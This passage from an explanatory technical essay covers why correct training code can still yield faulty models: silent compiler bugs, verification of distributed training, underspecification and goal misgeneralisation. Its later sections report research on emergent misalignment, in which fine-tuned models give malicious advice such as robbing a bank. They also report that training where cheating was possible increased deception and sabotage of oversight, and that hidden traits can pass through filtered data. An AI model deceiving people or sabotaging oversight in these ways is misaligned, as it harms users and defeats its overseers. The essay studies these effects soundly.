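The results match the theorems about exact arithmetic at 64 bits but not at 32 bits, PyTorch's default. Bertoin and colleagues followed one network through training and found that its smallest ReLU inputs were of similar size at both precisions. At 64 bits these inputs were well above the rounding error, but at 32 bits one of them became exactly zero. Larger networks and data sets made such zeros more likely.

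These figures measure how often gradients differ, so they do not establish that the trained models differ in quality. Bertoin and colleagues originally reported that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, relu′(0) = 0 gave a test accuracy more than 10 percentage points higher than relu′(0) = 1, based on two runs. But according to Boustany, they stated in a 2023 erratum that the effect on learning is considerably less pronounced than they first reported. The 10-point gap is therefore poor evidence that the choice matters.

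Boustany's training experiments also suggest that the choice of max-pooling rule has a small effect. To exaggerate the difference between the two rules, Boustany combined them as (1 − β) times the first plus β times the second. With two tied values and β = 1,000, the derivatives are −499 and 500, where the frameworks' rule gives 1 and 0. A 32-bit network still trained about as well as with the normal rule, but accuracy dropped at β = 10,000. At 16 bits, training was stable up to β = 100 and became unstable above 1,000. No framework uses β values near these, and at realistic values Boustany saw no effect on the loss or test accuracy.

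The exact value at a kink therefore seems to matter little for ordinary training, provided it is finite and moderate in size. It matters more when comparing two implementations. If one divides the derivative equally among tied values and the other assigns it all to the first, both rules are defensible, but the gradients can differ by far more than rounding error.

### Functions that jump

ReLU has a kink but is continuous. The theorem of Lee and colleagues also covers functions that jump, and for these a correct derivative can be useless. A programmer might train the classifier on the share of pictures it gets wrong instead of the cross-entropy loss. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes any prediction, so this share is constant around almost every weight setting. Automatic differentiation correctly returns a derivative of 0 there, and the weights never change, however bad the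 predictions are. The share improves only at jumps, which the theorem excludes because they occur on a set of weight settings with measure zero.

Averaging over random draws does not solve this problem, because the derivatives of single draws leave out any change in the probabilities. The earlier program that returns 10 or 0 is one example. For another, suppose a program returns 1 if θ + e > 0 and 0 otherwise, where e is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For θ in the same range, the average result is (1 + θ)/2, whose derivative is 1/2, but automatic differentiation returns 0 for almost every draw. Certigrad's preconditions exclude such a program.

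## Do compilers and parallel execution preserve what the network computes?

A correct loss and gradient are properties of the program a developer writes. Before that program runs, a network compiler may rewrite its operations for speed, and a large training run divides them among thousands of processors. Both changes should leave the results the same apart from rounding, but they sometimes introduce errors, often without a crash or warning.

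### What a network compiler changes

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, describe how PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, works in three stages:

1. **Graph capture.** The compiler follows the Python program as it runs and collects its tensor operations into a graph. For the clothing classifier, the graph of the forward pass contains the flattening, two multiplications, two additions and the ReLU.
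2. **Optimisation.** The compiler rewrites the graph. One common rewrite is operator fusion, which merges several operations into one routine. If the first layer's addition and ReLU run separately, each reads 64 × 512 numbers from memory and writes as many back. A fused routine reads each number once, does both steps and writes the result, which halves the traffic. The compiler also reuses memory, so a new tensor can take the place of one that the program no longer needs.
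3. **Code generation.** The compiler translates the graph into Triton, a language for GPU routines, or into C++ for ordinary processors. Other compilers then turn this code into machine instructions.

According to the PyTorch developer ezyang (2025), `torch.compile` does all this when the program first calls the function, then stores the compiled code for reuse. The stored code may be wrong for a later call, for example if the input has a different shape, so the compiler attaches conditions, called guards, and checks them before reusing the code.

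### Wrong outputs from compiled models

The first systematic study of bugs in neural-network compilers, published in 2021, covered 603 bugs in TVM, Glow and nGraph. Nearly 20% of them involved types, especially tensor types. These older compilers receive a complete graph, but `torch.compile` has to extract one from a running Python program, which can introduce more errors.

Li and colleagues searched two years of closed PyTorch issues, up to April 2025. They found 116 confirmed bugs that made a compiled model return wrong output without a crash or warning:

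| Where the bug occurs | Number | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Graph capture | 18 | The compiler does not fully follow a function that the user defined |
| Reuse of stored graphs | 5 | The guards overlook something that has changed |
| Translation of operators | 21 | An unusual parameter or input gets the wrong treatment |
| Code generation | 23 | The generated code uses an inaccurate formula or the wrong precision |
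| Changes to existing tensors | 25 | The compiler loses track of which tensors share memory |
| Memory layout | 14 | An operation expects the numbers in a different order |
| Elsewhere | 10 | Precision conversions, C++ compiler settings and faults in other libraries |

In one of the five reuse bugs, a model kept a counter and returned the next entry of the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 each time it ran. After compilation, six runs returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The guards did not track the counter, so the compiler reused an outdated graph.

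Wrong outputs are a large share of the compiler's serious problems. Of the 296 issues that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the year to April 2025, 138 concerned `torch.compile`. Of those 138, 57 (41.3%) were wrong outputs and 58 were crashes. Li and colleagues contrast the 41.3% with 26.3% in the 2021 study. But the newer figure covers only high-priority issues, so the comparison does not show that `torch.compile` is more prone to wrong outputs than the older compilers.

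Li and colleagues also report that a compiler bug kept OLMo, an open language model, from converging during training. The evidence is less clear than they suggest. According to its title, the issue they cite is only about the results of tests run during training, which changed with a new PyTorch version. A fault in those tests would make a model look worse without harming its weights.

### A likely token that disappeared

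A compiler bug can also affect a model after training. In 2025, Anthropic described such a case in a report on faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. An operation called top-k narrows the choice to the k most probable tokens, and the program then picks one of them at random, weighted by probability.

Claude's probabilities were in a 16-bit format, but Google's TPU chips do much of their arithmetic in 32 bits. Google's compiler, XLA, was allowed to keep the extra precision in some operations, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable. Suppose the highest probability is 0.4003, which the 16-bit format rounds up to about 0.4004. If one step stores the rounded value as a cutoff and the next compares the unrounded value with it, the most probable token falls below the cutoff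 and is dropped.

Anthropic had added a workaround for missing tokens in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. This bug affected the approximate version of top-k that the program used to save time. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation returned completely wrong results. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k, which is slightly slower.

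This bug would have been hard to find by testing top-k alone, because the fault depended on the surrounding program.

### Three ways to check one rewrite

Suppose the classifier's script divides the raw pixel values by 255, and its first layer only multiplies and applies ReLU, without adding anything. Let k = 1/255, let X be the 64 × 784 batch and let W be the 784 × 512 table of weights. A compiler could move the factor k to the end:

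relu((k·X)·W) → k·relu(X·W)

This saves time because the result has 32,768 entries, fewer than the batch's 50,176. In exact arithmetic, the two sides are equal if k is zero or positive. But if k is −1 and an entry of X·W is 2, the left side gives relu(−2) = 0 and the right side gives −2. Suppose the compiler's programmer forgot the condition that k must be zero or positive.

**Random differential testing** generates many models, runs each with and without the compiler, and compares the outputs. It finds this bug only if one of the models multiplies by a negative constant just before such a layer.

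**Proving the rewrite rule** covers all models at once. If s is an entry of X·W, an SMT solver can search for values of k and s where max(0, k·s) ≠ k·max(0, s). It might return k = −1 and s = 2. Once the programmer adds the condition k ≥ 0, no counterexample exists. TASO, which speeds up networks by replacing groups of operations, checks its replacement rules with a solver in this way, according to *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025). But the formula depends on moving k out of a sum of any length, and a solver that writes out every entry can confirm that this works only for particular sizes. TensorRight, a more recent tool, automatically proves rules for tensors of any size and number of dimensions.

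**Translation validation** would accept the compiled classifier, because 1/255 is positive, and reject a model with k = −1. Researchers have built such a validator for MLIR, a toolkit that many network compilers use to represent programs between the source and the final code.

### What random testing finds

A compiler fuzzer needs valid models, but most random combinations of operations break a shape rule. *NNSmith* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) solves this by giving an SMT solver each operation's shape conditions and adding an operation to a model only if some choice of sizes satisfies all the conditions. Some earlier fuzzers cut or padded tensors to make them fit, which could hide bugs. For example, TVM crashed on a model that added a tensor of shape (1, 1, 48) to one of shape (1, 2, 1, 48), but not on a version that first cut a larger tensor to the matching shape.

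With PyTorch's default starting weights, 56.8% of NNSmith's models with 20 operations produced infinity or NaN during the computation. Correct programs can treat such values differently, so a disagreement would be weak evidence of a bug. NNSmith therefore uses gradients to search for weights and inputs that keep every intermediate value finite, and it succeeds for 98% of models. In seven months it found 72 new bugs in TVM, PyTorch, TensorRT and ONNXRuntime. Developers had confirmed 58 of them when the paper appeared.

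These results don't show how many bugs a fuzzer misses. To measure this, Li and colleagues ran NNSmith and four newer fuzzers on the PyTorch versions that contained 77 of their 116 bugs. Together, the five fuzzers found 26 of the 77 bugs (33.8%). The best two found 12 each, and NNSmith found four.

| Kind of bug | Found by at least one fuzzer |
|---|---|
| Operator translation and code generation | 17 of 33 |
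| Shared memory and memory layout | 6 of 22 |
| Graph capture and reuse | 0 of 15 |
| Other | 3 of 7 |

The fuzzers usually run a compiled model once, so they can't catch a fault like the counter bug, which appeared only on the fifth run. They also concentrate on tensor calculations, while many capture bugs involve ordinary Python code or changes to PyTorch's settings. Even when a fuzzer used the faulty operator, it often didn't try the extreme value or unusual parameter that triggered the bug.

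Li and colleagues then used a language model to analyze the known bugs and alter PyTorch's own tests to create similar situations. The altered tests revealed 23 new wrong-output bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

One of the 23 involved shared memory. For a single row of data, the program worked as follows:

1. It doubled x = (0, 1) to get (0, 2).
2. It joined x to y = (0, 1), which gave c = (0, 2, 0, 1).
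3. It swapped the first two entries of c, which gave (2, 0, 0, 1).
4. It added x to the first two entries of c. The correct result is (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2).

The compiled program returned (4, 0), as it would if x and the start of c shared memory. The swap would then also turn x into (2, 0), and (2, 0) + (2, 0) = (4, 0). Joining two tensors normally copies them. A compiler can save memory by skipping the copy, but only if nothing changes an input or the joined tensor while the program still has to read the other.

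### Equal on paper, different in the machine

Even when k is positive, rounding can make the two versions differ in their last digits, and a check that required identical digits would reject many useful optimisations. Provers therefore usually treat tensor entries as real numbers.

As with Certigrad, a proof over real numbers can approve code that overflows. Suppose all 784 raw pixels are 255 and all the weights leading to one middle value are 0.5. The original program divides by 255 first and gets 784 · 0.5 = 392. The rewritten program first calculates 784 · 255 · 0.5 = 99,960. The largest number in one common 16-bit format is 65,504, so a program that stores this result in that format gets infinity, and dividing by 255 afterwards still gives infinity. By contrast, the MLIR validator initially assumes only that a floating-point operation gives equal outputs for equal inputs, and adds more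 facts about the arithmetic if the proof fails.

A test would detect the infinity if it used bright enough pictures. But the outputs of correct programs also differ slightly, so a test must allow some tolerance, and Liu and colleagues do not count close but unequal outputs as bugs. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the original model gives two classes scores of 5.004 and 5.000. A compiled model that returns 4.998 and 5.003 passes the test but predicts the other class.

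Some faults can escape both a proof over real numbers and a test with a loose tolerance. For example, PyTorch normally uses a special formula for one setting of a mathematical function, but `torch.compile` used a less accurate general formula instead.

### A missing sum

Dividing a network among GPUs also rewrites the program, adding operations that the original does not contain. Suppose two GPUs share the classifier's second layer. GPU A receives the first 256 of the 512 middle values and the matching 256 rows of the weight table, and GPU B receives the rest. Each GPU calculates a partial score for every class. An operation called all-reduce then adds the partial scores to get the correct ones and gives every GPU the totals.

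A smaller example has one middle value per GPU and two classes. The middle values are 1 and 2, and the rows of the table are (3, 1) and (0, 4):

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU A: 1 · (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| GPU B: 2 · (0, 4) | 0 | 8 |
| Correct scores | 3 | 9 |

If the programmer forgets the all-reduce, GPU A continues with (3, 1) and predicts class 1 instead of class 2. A shape checker does not catch the mistake, because the partial scores have the same shape as the correct ones. The same mistake in the backward pass produces wrong gradients.

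Lu and colleagues searched three training tools for bugs specific to dividing work across GPUs and found 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. Most came from splitting or converting an operation incorrectly, and about a third involved communication between GPUs.

### Proving a training plan correct

Lu and colleagues' tool, TrainVerify, checks the division of work before training starts. It compares a graph for the whole cluster with a specification, which is a graph for a single imaginary GPU with unlimited memory. Both graphs cover a full training step, including the backward pass and the weight update.

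For each tensor t in the single-GPU graph, the cluster holds pieces t₁, …, tₙ. The two graphs are equivalent if, for every input x,

t(x) = t₁(x) ⊕ … ⊕ tₙ(x).

The symbol ⊕ means joining the pieces if the GPUs hold different parts of the tensor, and adding them if the GPUs hold partial sums. If every GPU should hold a full copy, each piece must equal t. In the example above, GPU A should hold a copy of (3, 9) after the all-reduce. Without the all-reduce, GPU A holds (3, 1), so the equation fails.

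The proof has four steps:

1. TrainVerify records how the pieces of each tensor relate to the original.
2. It uses these records to cut both graphs into short matching stages.
3. For each stage, it replaces the tensors' entries with symbols for real numbers and carries out the operations on those symbols. It then asks an SMT solver whether the outputs can differ when the inputs match.
4. If every stage passes, the whole graphs are equivalent, because the outputs of one stage are the inputs of the next.

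A single stage of a large model can still contain millions of numbers, too many for a solver, so TrainVerify shrinks the tensors. Lu and colleagues prove that this is valid for operations in which every output entry comes from the same formula and the input positions the formula uses change at a constant rate from one output entry to the next. Matrix multiplication meets both conditions because entry (i, j) always combines row i of the first matrix with column j of the second.

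To see why a few entries are enough, suppose output entry i reads input position a·i + b. Entry 0 reads position b, and entry 1 reads position a + b. If two programs read the same positions for both entries, they have the same a and b, so they agree for every i. Checking two entries in that dimension is therefore enough, even if the original tensor has thousands. A dimension that the operation sums over also needs at least two entries, because with only one there is no addition to check. The shrunken tensors must still be large enough to divide among the GPUs.

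This argument would fail for an operation that treated the hundredth row differently from the others. Lu and colleagues say that most operations in language models are regular enough for the argument to hold, and they handle exceptions, such as looking up tokens in a table, separately. They also wrote the symbolic versions of all 40 operations by hand, so the proof depends on those versions being correct.

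TrainVerify checked plans for some of the largest open models on one 32-core machine:

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

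These times are short compared with training runs that last weeks. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues recreated 14 real bugs in a plan for a small cluster, and TrainVerify detected each within a minute. It also revealed new faults in nnScaler. In one, nnScaler divided a text among several GPUs but did not divide the table of token positions, so each GPU treated its part as the beginning of a text.

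A successful proof excludes many of the bugs that dividing the work can cause, but not all:

| Excluded | Outside the proof |
|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unnecessary communication | Faults inside GPU routines and communication libraries |
| Communication between the wrong GPUs | Wrong memory layout or padding |
| Tensors or operations split in the wrong way | Updates that reach only some of the stored gradients |
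| Wrong scaling of the loss or the gradient's length | Rounding and low-precision errors |
| An order of work that changes the result | An order of work that is correct but slow |

TrainVerify would probably have missed the error in BLOOM's training, in which only the first GPU clipped the gradients of certain layers. The error was in the optimiser, which the current version of TrainVerify represents as a simple update on each GPU.

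Some training plans also change the calculation on purpose. DeepSeek-V3, for example, sends different tokens through different parts of the network, and its plan limits how many machines each token can reach. TrainVerify lets the user replace such a shortcut with the exact calculation, but the proof then applies to a slightly different plan from the one that runs.

### Comparing actual numbers

In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) run one training step on a single GPU and one on several GPUs, with the same weights and data, and compare the tensors inside the network. They considered a solver-based proof but decided against it because large training programs contain hand-written GPU routines that are difficult to translate into formulas, and solvers can be very slow with non-linear arithmetic.

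The main difficulty is deciding how large a difference is suspicious. TTrace runs the single-GPU program twice, changing the inputs the second time by about the size of a rounding error. If this changes a layer's output by 1%, a 1% difference in that output between the single-GPU and multi-GPU programs is no cause for concern. In the examples that Jiang, Fu and colleagues measured, rounding differences were about as large as the precision of the 16-bit format, while two bugs caused errors around 100 times larger.

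An early error can also make every later tensor look wrong. To find the source, TTrace reruns the step and gives each layer the same input in both programs, so errors no longer carry over from one layer to the next.

One test case for TTrace was a bug in Megatron-LM that selected the wrong entries from a table divided among GPUs. Training ran for more than 4,000 steps, or six hours and 40 minutes, before the loss differed from the correct one by 3%. TTrace found the bug after one step, in 54 seconds. It also detected ten other known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, a related Nvidia library.

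TTrace runs the real GPU code, so it can catch faults in routines that TrainVerify assumes are correct. But it checks only the inputs and cluster sizes that someone tries. It also needs a version of the model that fits on one GPU, so it can miss a bug that appears only at full scale.

TTrace's measure of difference can also hide small faults. It divides the Euclidean norm of the difference between two tensors by the norm of the correct one. Suppose a tensor has a million entries, all equal to 1, and a bug changes one of them to 0. The difference has norm 1 and the correct tensor has norm 1,000, so the relative error is 0.1%. Rounding to the 16-bit format used in the experiments can change a number by up to 0.4%, so TTrace would probably classify the bug as rounding error.

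### Faster proofs with rewrite rules

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, which compares graphs without reasoning about each entry of a tensor. Scalify represents the single-processor graph and the distributed graph in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal, and applies rules that add further facts. For the split layer above, one rule establishes that the two GPUs' products are partial sums of the full product, and another that an all-reduce turns partial sums into the total. If the final outputs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. If the all-reduce is missing, the outputs stay in separate groups, and Scalify reports the first operation whose inputs match but whose output does not.

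Scalify is good at finding errors in the order of data. In one Amazon library, a program processed several texts at once and stored their tokens in alternation. With two texts A and B of three tokens each, the order would be A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3. The program reshaped this list into two rows of three, (A1, B1, A2) and (B2, A3, B3), mixing the texts. It should have made three rows of two and then transposed them, which gives the same shape but keeps each text in its own row.

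Scalify detected 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software. It checked the version of Llama 3 with 405 billion weights in two minutes and 37 seconds, partly because it reuses its analysis for identical layers. Zulkifli and colleagues say that TrainVerify takes days on this model, but Lu and colleagues report eight hours. These times don't show how much faster Scalify would be at the same task, because Scalify checked how a finished model runs on 32 processor cores, without the backward pass, while TrainVerify checked a full training step on 8,192 GPUs.

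Scalify can approve a faulty graph if a rewrite rule is wrong, and it can reject a correct graph if a rule is missing. Missing rules are especially likely when two versions of one model are written for different frameworks. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), the differences between such versions are often specific to a framework and hard to list in advance.

*Prism* (2026) applies e-graphs to the work inside a single GPU, which has many small processors. Prism searches for faster versions of a tensor program and checks whether each candidate computes the same function as the original. Its rules resemble those for a cluster. For example, dividing a tensor among the processors and joining the parts must restore the original tensor.

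## Why can correct training code produce a model that nobody intended?

Suppose every check described so far succeeds. The shapes fit, the gradient is the derivative of the loss, the compiler and the GPUs compute what the script describes, and no silent coding error spoils the run. The weights are then exactly what the training algorithm T yields from this data, this seed and these settings:

w = T(data, seed, settings).

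Developers usually want to know whether the learned model f_w has some property, such as recognising sneakers in a shop's own photographs. A proof that the code implements T does not establish this by itself, because the property also depends on which examples the data contain, what the loss or reward favours, and how the model generalises to inputs outside its training data.

This argument also applies to a deterministic pipeline. Fixing the data, seed and settings determines every bit of the weights, but it specifies the model only as "whatever this run produces". The phrase "the billionth decimal digit of π" is just as exact, yet a proof that a program computes that digit correctly does not establish whether the digit is even. Someone has to run the program and look. Examining a model is much harder than reading a digit, because the model is a function with far more possible inputs than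 anyone can test. Training with a different seed produces a different function, which has to be examined separately.

A sorting program, by contrast, must output the same entries as its input, in ascending order. This specification describes the wanted result without referring to the program, so a proof can show that the program meets it for every list before anyone runs the code. Developers train a classifier because nobody can write such a description of a sneaker in terms of pixels. The training procedure does guarantee some properties of the model, but not that it will recognize sneakers correctly.

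### Two weights and one equation

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Let f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the training data the two inputs are always equal, and the target is their common value, so the model should return 1 for (1, 1) and 3 for (3, 3). For an example (a, a), the squared-error loss is

L = ½(w₁a + w₂a − a)² = ½a²(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

The loss is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. Its derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are both a²(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so each update subtracts the same amount from both weights. With a small enough learning rate, the sum approaches 1, but the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes.

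Here are two runs on the example (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.25:

| | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after one update | (0.25, 0.25) | (1.75, −0.25) |
| Weights after two updates | (0.375, 0.375) | (1.625, −0.375) |
| Weights in the limit | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Prediction for (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction for (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

The prediction for (1, −1) is w₁ − w₂, which training leaves at its starting value. A run that starts at (d, 0) therefore predicts d for that input, whatever d is. A test set in which the two inputs are also always equal would not reveal this, since both models make no errors on it. The code is simple enough to prove fully correct, and the same proof covers both runs.

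It is also unclear which prediction is right for (1, −1), because the two inputs have no common value. The answer is 0 if the developer wanted the average of the inputs and 1 if the developer wanted the first input. Adding a training example such as (1, 0) with target 1 would force the weights to (1, 0), but the developer would first have to notice the ambiguity and decide which answer is right.

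### Equal test scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These models may still behave very differently on other data.

D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. In the early weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early case numbers equally well. But in the model, the infected share of the population peaks at about 30% with the first pair and under 5% with the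 second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined which forecast they got, much as the starting difference does in the two-weight model.

Neural networks behave similarly. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times, which means they continued its training on a new task, deciding whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On ordinary test examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

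The researchers then tested sentence pairs that a model cannot judge by comparing words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. A model that assumes shared words mean implication gets every such pair wrong, but it can do well on the ordinary test because that assumption usually holds there. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the models that handled word order relatively well and those that relied on shared words occupy separate low-loss regions of weight space.

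The models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues tested, and varied mainly on the other one. Underspecification therefore does not make everything about a model arbitrary, but the ordinary test score did not indicate which behaviour would vary.

D'Amour and colleagues did a similar experiment with image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed, and then tested the models on altered or unusual pictures:

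| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The random seed affected scores on pixelated pictures about 24 times as much as scores on ordinary ones. Choosing the model with the best score on ordinary pictures would not solve this, because that score was only weakly related to scores on altered pictures. Scores for a larger classifier with much more initial training also varied more on altered pictures than on ordinary ones.

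The same group examined a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten models differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type that was not in the training data than on the standard test. Two of the models gave predicted probabilities that were about as reliable as each other's on each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. A clinic with the new camera could not have used the standard test to tell which model it had received.

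Data can mislead a correct program in ways other than underspecification. In one skin-cancer data set, doctors had marked suspicious spots with surgical ink before photographing them. The ink helps predict the diagnosis, so a model that uses it gets a better test score than one that ignores it. Every high-scoring run is therefore likely to have the same defect, and comparing runs with different random seeds will not expose it.

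These experiments used models that are now old and small. Repeating them with the largest current models would require training each one dozens of times. But even if the seed made no difference, correct code could still produce a model that nobody intended, because every run might learn the same unwanted behavior.

### A coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, an agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal even though the reward is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and receives its only reward, worth 10, when it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, just as x₁ and x₂ were equal in the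 two-weight model.

When the researchers put the coin in random places, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on, whereas an agent trained on a badly specified reward does something unwanted and scores well.

An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, so its success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent.

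The agent might also have learned to reach the wall at the end of the level rather than to move in one direction. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept going through it every time. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. One training run had thus produced two components that learned different substitutes for the coin.

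In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is an error depends on whether the developer wanted it to seek the colour or the shape, and no one can tell which from the code or the training data.

More varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing it anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere. The fix is simple, but someone has to realise that the coin's position might change. That is easy in a game with a handful of objects, but nobody can list all the features that happen to coincide in the training data of a system that answers questions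 on any subject.

### Bad advice about cars, bad advice about everything

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning language models on a narrow task changed their behaviour broadly, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. After training on this data, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

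According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the data presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and the context in which the model supplied it mattered. Betley and colleagues had asked experts before publication what they expected, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the result greatly surprised those experts.

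Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, and only the incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned. For example, when asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars began by suggesting robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

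The training code in these experiments correctly raised the probability of the answers in the data, and a proof of its correctness would have held whether those answers gave good or bad advice. But a model can fit training data containing bad advice about cars in more than one way. It can learn something specific to cars, or it can become more likely to take on the character of someone who gives harmful advice in general.

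Wang and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal values down into many features, and looked for features that became more active after the fine-tuning. One of these corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding it to the internal values of the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. Only about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

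Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, the model became misaligned in several fields. A reward is a single number and conveys much less than a written answer, so the broad change must have been easy to reach from the original model.

Narrow training does not always cause emergent misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models on three kinds of harmful advice, with ordinary conversations making up half of the data. Only one of the six resulting models was clearly misaligned, in 18% of its answers. When Wang and colleagues trained models on wrong answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Training on real coding tasks in which the model could cheat led to more deception and more sabotage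 of oversight, but not to broad malice. The outcome depends on details of the data and the original model, and no one can yet calculate it from them in advance.

### Where the goblins came from

A harmless example from ChatGPT shows how a reward for one situation can affect a model's behavior in others. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Later models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures even more often, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a personality called "Nerdy", which users could select for a playful style.

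Responses in the Nerdy style made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the data sets examined.

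This reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. Yet as mentions of creatures became more common in the nerdy outputs, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs produced without those instructions. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and describes a loop that could spread them further. In this loop, training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins, the model produces more of these outputs, and developers then use some of its outputs as training examples. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor.

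OpenAI's account of the goblins mentions no coding error. A simple specification could have exposed OpenAI's earlier mistake, the reward with the wrong sign. For the goblins, the specification would be that mentioning a goblin must not raise a playful answer's score. This is easy to state and test, but nobody would have thought of it before the goblins appeared.

The evidence that the reward favoured creatures is direct, but the evidence for the spread is weaker because OpenAI did not report a run with only the reward removed. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding product.

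### Traits that the data do not show

Filtering works for goblins because the word is visible. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data that contain no visible trace of it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as cats.
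2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal. In some cases it names the teacher's favourite much more often than before.

Nief and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on a technical setting. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves a table of weights W₀ unchanged and trains a correction to it:

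W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA.

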